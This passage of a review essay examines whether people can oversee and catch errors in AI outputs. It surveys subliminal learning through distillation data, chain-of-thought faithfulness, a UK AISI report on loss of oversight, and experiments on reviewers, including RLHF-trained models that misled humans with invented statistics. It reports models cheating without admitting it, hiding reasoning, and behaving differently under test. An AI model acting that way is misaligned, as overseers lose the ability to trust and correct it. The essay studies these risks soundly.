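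The retrieved documents are also only moderately relevant. An expert scored documents retrieved for 98 conversations, using an earlier version of the retrieval settings, on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43.

Exact matching misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. In longer snippets, the changed names split the code into fragments that appeared in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

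A match may also have little to do with the part of the answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions back to its training data. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% were in its explanation and about 1% were in the decision. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, a reviewer would learn little from the matching documents about why the model had judged an action wrong.

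### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even someone who had all the data and enough time to read it could miss something important. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. It occurs during distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

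1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. They discarded any response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They trained a student, which began as a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

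They also trained a control student on numbers from a model with no special preference.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' version, which used GPT-4.1, student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Another teacher tended to give harmful answers, and its student began giving them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

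Filtering fails here because the numbers contain no references to owls that could be removed. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, which draws on an interview with Cloud, describes the signals as invisible to normal filtering or inspection. van der Weijden and colleagues tested this by training a simple statistical classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both sets of numbers had the same quirks, such as too many sequences like 123 and 678.

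The effect can be large but uneven. One student model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Other students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored, and Ministral, one of the three models tested, showed almost no effect.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning mainly when teacher and student were based on the same model. They also proved that if the two start with the same parameters, a small enough step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, which helps to explain the finding.

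A simplified version of the theorem shows why. Let *d* be the small parameter change that turned the base model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the base model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small parameter changes. If the student starts as the base model, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. Training to reduce the squared difference first changes the student's parameters in proportion to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this step with *d* is proportional to *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd*, which equals |*Jd*|² and so can't be negative. This step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from a different model, it has a different matrix, and the dot product could be positive or negative. The theorem applies only indirectly to the owl experiment, because the teacher there got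 its preference from an instruction that didn't change its parameters.

A shared base model helps but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models from the Pythia family. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the target animal than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

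Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-cost training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with matching instructions but only 12.9% of the time with none, close to an untrained model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, observed the effect after training all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. But because the effect depends so much on the settings, the trait may often fail to reach a product.

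### Finding what readers miss

Looking at thousands of the number sequences together might help, although reading them one at a time doesn't. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had started a sequence with each number. The random numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Some of the signal is therefore in simple frequencies, which a computer can count but a reader wouldn't notice.

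*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary text. It studied collections of short answers written by a biased teacher model. Such collections can pass the bias to a model from a different family, even after researchers remove every explicit mention of it. Checks on individual answers had failed to detect these biases reliably, even when the checker knew what to look for. Jürß and Liò compared each answer with a clean model's answer to the same prompt, averaged the differences in meaning across the collection, and looked up the 20 terms closest to that average. When the clean model was an unbiased copy of the teacher, the terms pointed to the right bias in 97% of cases and to any given wrong one in 7%. Without that copy, the figures were 57% and 11%. For a collection biased towards the UK, one version of the method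 produced words like "telly" and "bloke". However, every answer in these collections came from a biased teacher, and a real dataset might be only partly affected.

Reviewers can also examine the student instead of the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher. Each dataset teaches different skills, but the hidden trait should change the parameters in much the same way every time. The method finds the most consistent change by dividing the average change in each direction by how much it varies between datasets. The researchers then exaggerate that change until the model starts mentioning the trait in answers to unrelated questions. This revealed the animal preferences they had given the teacher, although nothing in the method specified which animals to look for. The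 method always finds some consistent change, though, so a person still has to decide whether it represents a trait.

Subliminal learning is strong evidence that reading synthetic data cannot establish that it is safe. It is weaker evidence that reviewers will catch fewer errors, because the experiments measured models' preferences. Reviewers can discover a model's obsession with owls by asking it, without inspecting the training data. Traits that nobody thinks to ask about are more worrying. Egan and colleagues imagine a politically biased model that writes code or mathematics for training its successors, which then pick up the bias.

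### Whether a chain of thought shows how a model got its answer

A chain of thought is much shorter than the training data and relates directly to the answer under review. It is useful as a clue only if it is readable and reflects how the model actually reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

There is some reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be faithful on hard problems. Most people can add 7 and 5 in their heads but need paper for long division, and the paper then shows how they did it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that writing out the steps makes models more capable and puts more of the relevant computation into words. This applies especially to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When an ordinary model writes out its reasoning at a user's request, that text is under the same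 pressure to look helpful as any other output.

Models may need to write out less of their reasoning as they improve. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task models can complete without writing any reasoning at all. The concern is that if models can reason extensively without writing it down, the people monitoring them won't easily see why they acted as they did.

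Models' chains of thought already sometimes omit important facts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models for cheating, defined as reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and every model attempted it. The models often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought and didn't reliably admit it when asked. A chain of thought that mentions cheating is a good reason to investigate, but an innocent-looking one is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

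Some chains of thought are also hard to read. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, quotes phrases such as "Glean disclaim disclaim" and notes that models seem to use "watchers" to mean human overseers. The essay also quotes a model admitting in fairly plain English that it had manipulated its inputs. Striking examples like these show that model reasoning can be either obscure or plain, but they don't show how often each occurs.

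A reviewer can use a chain of thought to check an answer or to predict how the model will handle other cases. Only prediction requires the chain of thought to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Suppose a model recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient has poor kidney function. The reviewer can look up the kidney test and the dosing guideline and confirm that the recommendation is right, even if the model reached it some other way. But if the reviewer wants to predict whether the model will also consider kidney function for the next patient, it matters whether kidney function actually influenced this recommendation. Even a faithful chain of thought can be wrong, since a model that has learned the wrong dose may report its reasoning accurately without indicating any uncertainty.

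### What specialists expect

In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for UK AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined whether AI systems will become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature, and added their own analysis. They concluded that today's oversight methods depend on conditions that are likely to deteriorate unless developers intervene.

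UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the report, describes four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. Existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems, but they depend on features that developers might not preserve, such as reasoning in text. Developers don't routinely track many of these features, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

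The number of possible problems doesn't tell us how likely any of them is, so the report also rates their likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 75% that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. These ratings are the judgement of people who study the problem, and the experts disagreed on several important points:

- whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text
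- whether watching and restricting what a model does will be enough to prevent harm
- whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal anything about its behaviour in real use
- whether training a model to be honest or transparent will still work outside the training environment

If the first of these happens, overseers will lose the signal the report considers most informative. Methods that examine a model's internal activity could partly replace it, but most are not yet mature enough. The report recommends that developers preserve text-based reasoning where possible and avoid training on the signals they rely on most, so that those signals remain an independent check.

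The report is mainly about catching undesired behaviour, which is a different problem from checking whether a summary or a legal memo is right. Taylor's personal view is that overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, except perhaps sloppy work. Problems the model itself is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. Everyday errors, such as a misremembered date, are often of this second kind.

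### When opacity makes errors harder to recognise

Less inspectable training data leads to fewer recognised errors only if reviewers would otherwise have used the data to find errors, and most never did. A doctor checking an AI-drafted note has the patient's history and their own memory of the visit, so keeping trillions of words of web training text secret hardly affects how many errors they catch. Developers, auditors and researchers who look for problems across a whole model lose more from this secrecy.

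A correct answer is correct regardless of the training data, but reviewers who can't inspect that data can conclude less from the answer about the model's other outputs. A model that saw an exam in training may answer every question on it correctly but do worse on new questions, and only someone with access to the training data can check whether it includes the exam.

Lacking access to training data and model reasoning hurts reviewers most when they can't check an output directly. A reviewer judging whether a long-term forecast is reasonable, for example, may only be able to examine the source of its assumptions and the reasoning behind it. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of reviewers a tracing tool or a chain of thought, withholding it from another group, and comparing how often each catches errors in such outputs.

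### The comparison with human experts

Human experts are opaque too. Nobody can list everything a surgeon has read or trace how a chess grandmaster chose a move, and people are poor at explaining their own intuitions. We trust experts largely because of their track record, so it seems unfair to demand more than that from a model.

This objection is right that inspection isn't the only basis for trust. In some ways, a track record is easier to establish for a model than for a person. Evaluators can give the same model 10,000 questions in a day, whereas a surgeon might take decades to perform that many operations. If a model answers *n* independent, representative questions without error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred correct answers in a row would therefore suggest an error rate below about 1%.

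But this limit assumes that reviewers would notice every error. If they catch only a fraction *c* of errors, the limit rises to about 3/(*nc*). For example, if they catch 20%, three hundred approved answers are consistent with an error rate of up to 5%. If reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of error, even a million approvals are no evidence of how often it occurs.

A model's record can also go out of date quickly, because a company may replace the model within months and the new version needs a record of its own. A surgeon changes much less from one year to the next. Some models can detect tests and behave differently during them, so their results may not represent how they behave in ordinary use. Human experts also behave better when someone is watching, but patients and colleagues see their ordinary work for years. We don't rely on records alone for people either, since doctors have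 to pass examinations and answer for their mistakes.

The comparison therefore works well in fields such as weather forecasting, where anyone can compare yesterday's prediction with today's weather. It gives much less reassurance about advice that nobody checks against the outcome, and a human expert's record isn't much use in those fields either.

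## Experiments with reviewers who are not specialists

Reviewers who can't inspect a model's training data or reasoning can still question the model, look things up and run tests. Several experiments have measured how well these methods work when the reviewer is less expert in the subject than the model.

Ideally, such an experiment would use a model that outperforms any person, but then nobody could mark the results. Sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people work with the model to try to get reliable answers, without help from the specialists, who only mark the results at the end.

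### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version of this design. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the specialists. One task used questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five.

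People who chatted with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided. This result was encouraging because it suggested that people could get good answers from a model that often made mistakes, even on subjects they didn't know well.

The very small experiment had five people on each task and 100 questions. In each group, one person working without the model scored far higher than the other four, with 84% against their 57% on the exam questions and 89% against their 49% on the stories. Both people also beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues left them out because sandwiching only makes sense if participants lack something the model can provide. The published gains therefore come from four people per task.

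### What people already knew

A person could beat the model in two ways. They could spot its bad arguments, or they could answer the questions they already know and copy the model's answers to the rest. Only the first would still work if the model had all of the person's knowledge.

Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions. If they guess the other 60, they will score about 55. A model that gets 70% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions right scores 70. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 42 = 82. That is 12 points better than the model and 27 better than the person alone, without evaluating any arguments. They catch 12 of the model's 30 errors, all on questions they already knew. If a better model made errors only on the other 60 questions, this strategy would catch none of them.

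In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this strategy in the transcripts of the 2022 experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

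This makes it likely that people's own knowledge explains part of the gain, but it doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. People probably ask more about hard questions, which they would be more likely to get wrong anyway. Prior knowledge also doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, because participants hadn't read the stories. On those questions, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference to their accuracy. They still beat the model, perhaps because they could find a relevant passage and compare it with the model's answers.

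### Showing people arguments for both answers

Recchia's team then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiment in full.

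The 192 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each answered four questions. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants first gave their own answer and said how confident they were, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Before the chat, half the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This is a very short version of debate, and the researchers hoped it would reduce confirmation bias by making people consider both answers.

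| | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants before the chat | 55% | 51–58% |
| After the chat, without the arguments | 69% | 65–73% |
| After the chat, with both arguments | 73% | 69–77% |
| Model alone | 75% | |

Talking to the model helped, but participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong. Across these 192 cases, they gave the right answer in 72, or about 38%, less than they would have achieved by tossing a coin. Their overall score of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right, so they lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by catching errors.

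Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how people had caught the errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways. In the other 12, some participants learned nothing useful from the chat, and a few apparently selected the opposite of what they meant. Questioning the model therefore accounts for correct answers on only about a fifth of the questions it had got wrong.

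Showing participants both arguments seemed to make them more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. If the whole four-point difference in accuracy between the two groups came from the model's errors, participants who saw both arguments would have caught about 16 percentage points more of those errors. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Participants who saw both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

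A possible bonus of £6 made no detectable difference either. The researchers acknowledge that participants spent only about seven minutes on each question, had no outside source to check against, and may not have tried very hard. They also warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

### Looking things up

In the team's main experiment, reviewers had more time and access to the internet. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in the UK $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions on the same subjects as before, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave their initial view, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and updated their view. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final verdict. The researchers told them that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".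 GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12.

GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six suggested questions to research when checking its answer. For example, if it had translated a sentence into Lojban, it might suggest looking up the exact meaning of a word. These suggestions made no significant difference. Participants who received them got 73% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with 74% and 4 points for those who didn't. Specialists examined the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer.

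A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 82%. They were not randomly assigned to this group. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong, but ten people are too few to be sure.

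The most worrying result was that online research made people, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident in the AI's answer, and a search finds contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the reviewer finds none, their confidence should rise to 79%, and if they find some, it should fall to 50%. Their confidence would rise for most wrong answers, but their average confidence across all wrong answers would fall to about 71%. More generally, if people weigh evidence correctly, research should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers or leave it unchanged.

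The participants' average rose, so they probably treated a failure to find contrary evidence as stronger support than it was. Recchia's team attributes this to confirmation bias. Alternatively, some questions may have led people to misleading web pages, which could have had a large effect because there were only 12 wrong answers. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the rise came from seeing the AI's answer first, since it had no large, randomly assigned group that did the same research without seeing that answer.

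Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple kinds of help they tested and to questions with two possible answers. Specialist reviewers, or a debate with several rounds, might do better. Earlier experiments had found that debate helps people more than hearing from a single AI adviser, but the adviser in those experiments argued for the right answer only half the time. Recchia's team knew of no published experiment in which any such method had helped human reviewers more than showing them a leading model's own best answer.

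### Training a model to win approval

According to the argument about optimisation pressure, training on human approval will leave the errors that people are worst at catching. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing the same model before and after this training.

The study used two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage from QuALITY and argued for its choice, and reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Reviewers had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The reviewers were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and answering questions, and ten engineering and computer science students who could program in Python. They earned more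 for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model in two ways. One reward imitated people's verdicts on arguments about these passages. The other came from the preferences of ordinary users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to do the same for the programming task. Reviewers in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

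Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved their outputs more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Catch rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

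The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the drop isn't due to harder questions. A reviewer who was 50% sure counts as having caught the error, so the rates are slightly too high. Reviewers didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one.

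Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations that reviewers believed. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full set. A program from the original model passed 58% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

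Unlike in the earlier filtering example, more errors got through, because the models made about as many errors as before and reviewers caught a smaller share of them. This happened because of what the training rewarded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled reviewers much less often.

The programming result is less surprising than it looks because the researchers trained a model to pass simple tests and then gave its programs to people who mostly write simple tests. The reading result for the model trained on users' preferences is harder to dismiss, because developers often train models on such preferences. But reviewers had only three minutes to judge answers about a passage that would take about 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's account of it. Both models were also small, with about seven billion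 parameters each. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can make people worse at catching errors. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in current products, whose developers also reward correct answers wherever they can check them.

### Learning to distrust an assistant

Reviewers might make up for all this by learning which systems to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do so even in an extreme case, where the assistant is wrong every time. They ran four experiments, and the largest kept 420 undergraduates after exclusions. It worked as follows:

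1. Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence.
2. They discussed four of these questions with an assistant, which argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. They could then change their answers.
3. Half of them learned the correct answer after each question, and the others got no feedback.
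4. They then discussed the question they had been most confidently right about, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

The assistant was GPT-4.5, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to make false claims. Some students didn't have a conversation and instead saw a one-line hint that stated the assistant's answer. On the final question, students started out 95% confident in the right answer. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong one:

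| | Assistant had been right every time | Assistant had been wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students learned to discount the bad assistant only when they were told the correct answers. Without feedback, it persuaded about as many people as the good one, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Students also started out with high trust. In another experiment, where every student received feedback, those who hadn't been sure of their answer still followed the assistant 61% of the time after seeing it get four questions in a row wrong.

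Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. When the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right but only 48% if it was wrong. Yet resisting these false arguments didn't make them more sceptical on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. A reviewer could similarly correct several mistakes in a set of AI-written reports and trust the next report just as much.

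Whether people could tell true arguments from false ones depended on how confident they had been beforehand. Across all four experiments, people who started out 50% confident were about equally likely to accept either. Among people who started out 90% confident, the assistant was about 17 points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the reanalysis of the 2022 experiment, people also resisted false answers best when they already had a view of their own. But confidence is an unreliable guide to knowledge, since participants were wrong 45% of the time even when they were at least 90% confident.

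Ordinary assistants are rarely wrong every time, and developers don't normally tell them to argue for falsehoods. The students also earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations. People with more at stake might be more careful, or might look for feedback themselves. But the experiment supports the earlier point that reviewers need to find out what they missed, which many reviewers of AI output never do.

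### Limits of these designs

None of these experiments can show whether people now catch fewer errors than they used to, because none compares reviewers' catch rates across successive generations of models. Comparing one experiment with another doesn't help, since they used different tasks and time limits. Wen's team came closest by comparing the same models before and after training.

Most of the models tested are also old. GPT-3.5 often contradicted itself, which helped some participants catch its errors. Newer models are probably more consistent, so the same questioning might expose fewer errors. They can also cite sources more reliably, which should make checking easier. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

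Short time limits explain some of the poor results, but probably not all of them. In the online research experiment, participants had 20 minutes for a single question. The researchers told a second group that it could take longer and offered a $15 bonus for most correct answers, but few used the extra time. The second group still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

Averages for paid online participants may also underestimate what carefully chosen reviewers could achieve. Some people don't take such work seriously, and at least one of the freelancers passed the task on to someone else. But the two people Bowman's team excluded, and the two best researchers in the group that saw no AI answers, did far better than everyone else. An organisation that tested its reviewers could select people like them. Professional reviewers also have knowledge of their field that these participants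 lacked.

The questions were also unusually easy to mark, because they usually had just two possible answers and a participant who rejected the wrong one automatically had the right one. Someone reviewing a ten-page report doesn't know whether it contains an error, and has to find one before they can reject or correct anything. Measuring catch rates requires reference answers, so these experiments can't cover questions on which specialists disagree, which are the ones that worry the pessimists most.

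## Experiments with doctors, teachers and other professionals

Professional reviewers can check an AI's answer against years of experience. A doctor who has listened to thousands of hearts should notice when software labels a murmur as normal. But this experience only helps if the doctor relies on it when the software's answer contradicts it. Researchers have tested whether professionals do so by showing them wrong answers from an AI, or from what they believe is an AI, and counting how many they accept.

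### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents (who work under supervision) and 11 experienced doctors.

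The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but they had edited its answers so that it got steadily worse. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI was right about nine, then six, then five, then none. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was failing.

With the AI's help, physicians classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, so they would have done better by copying it. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who judged the same recordings without it.

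Because the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, the physicians' accuracy there equals the share of AI errors they caught, which was 58%. Guessing at random would have caught half. A physician who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its answers.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Physicians' trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. They also became less confident in their own answers, even those they gave before seeing the AI's, although the accuracy of those answers did not fall significantly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The procedure did not include telling physicians the correct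 answers, so their position was much like that of the students who never found out that their assistant was always wrong.

Doctors have also failed to notice a poor system in real hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees these alerts one patient at a time has little chance of working out these error rates.

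The heart-sound experiment tested a more extreme failure than most real ones, since working systems are rarely wrong every time. The task was also artificial, which probably made it harder. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and ten recordings are too few to be sure that a system has gone from nine right answers to six. Schlicker and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures. But the physicians who first judged those recordings without the AI saw the same mismatched pictures, and their accuracy didn't drop significantly, so the AI's answers probably caused most of the loss of accuracy. Experience made no detectable difference, though with only 11 experienced doctors the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

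### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for preventing automation bias is cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think for themselves before they can accept an AI's answer. The simplest version requires them to record their own verdict first. To test this, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the physicians to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, then decide whether to change their classification. The other half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording.

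Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This doesn't establish that judging first does harm, because a rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −2 to 27 percentage points, which includes zero. But judging first clearly did not produce a large benefit.

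These physicians had already done the thinking that cognitive forcing is supposed to produce, yet their first answers were more accurate than their final ones. They must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the last block, every answer they changed to match the AI became wrong. Requiring reviewers to give their own verdict first can't make them confident enough to keep it.

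The method may still be worth using for other reasons. It records what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's output, so an organisation can check how often the AI changes people's minds and whether those changes are improvements. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although they would spend longer on each case.

### How much experience helped radiologists

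The best-known evidence on the effect of experience comes from a 2023 study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

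| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The table also shows that experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore learn very little about which of them could catch the AI's errors.

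These figures exaggerate the damage from wrong suggestions in some respects. They compare radiologists' accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones, instead of with their accuracy without any suggestion, and right suggestions probably helped some radiologists reach 80%. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category also counts as incorrect, so radiologists caught somewhat more wrong suggestions than the last column shows. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers.

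An AI can also mislead a radiologist by failing to point something out. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat an unmarked image as a sign that there is nothing to find. Omissions in other kinds of AI output may be hard to catch for the same reason.

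Professionals may not notice when information they are given has influenced their judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The listed prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement. The experiment did not involve AI, but it is a reason to be cautious about professionals' own accounts of whether they check AI output independently.

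### Why pathologists seemed harder to mislead

A study of pathologists found much less evidence of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. All but three were fully qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each expert assessed 20 images alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with help from an AI system.

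Unlike the AI in the other experiments, this one was a working model that made its own mistakes. It was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one type of DNA test. People made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of these, a person who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side after seeing its wrong estimate. In 29, a correct AI estimate led the person to fix a mistake.

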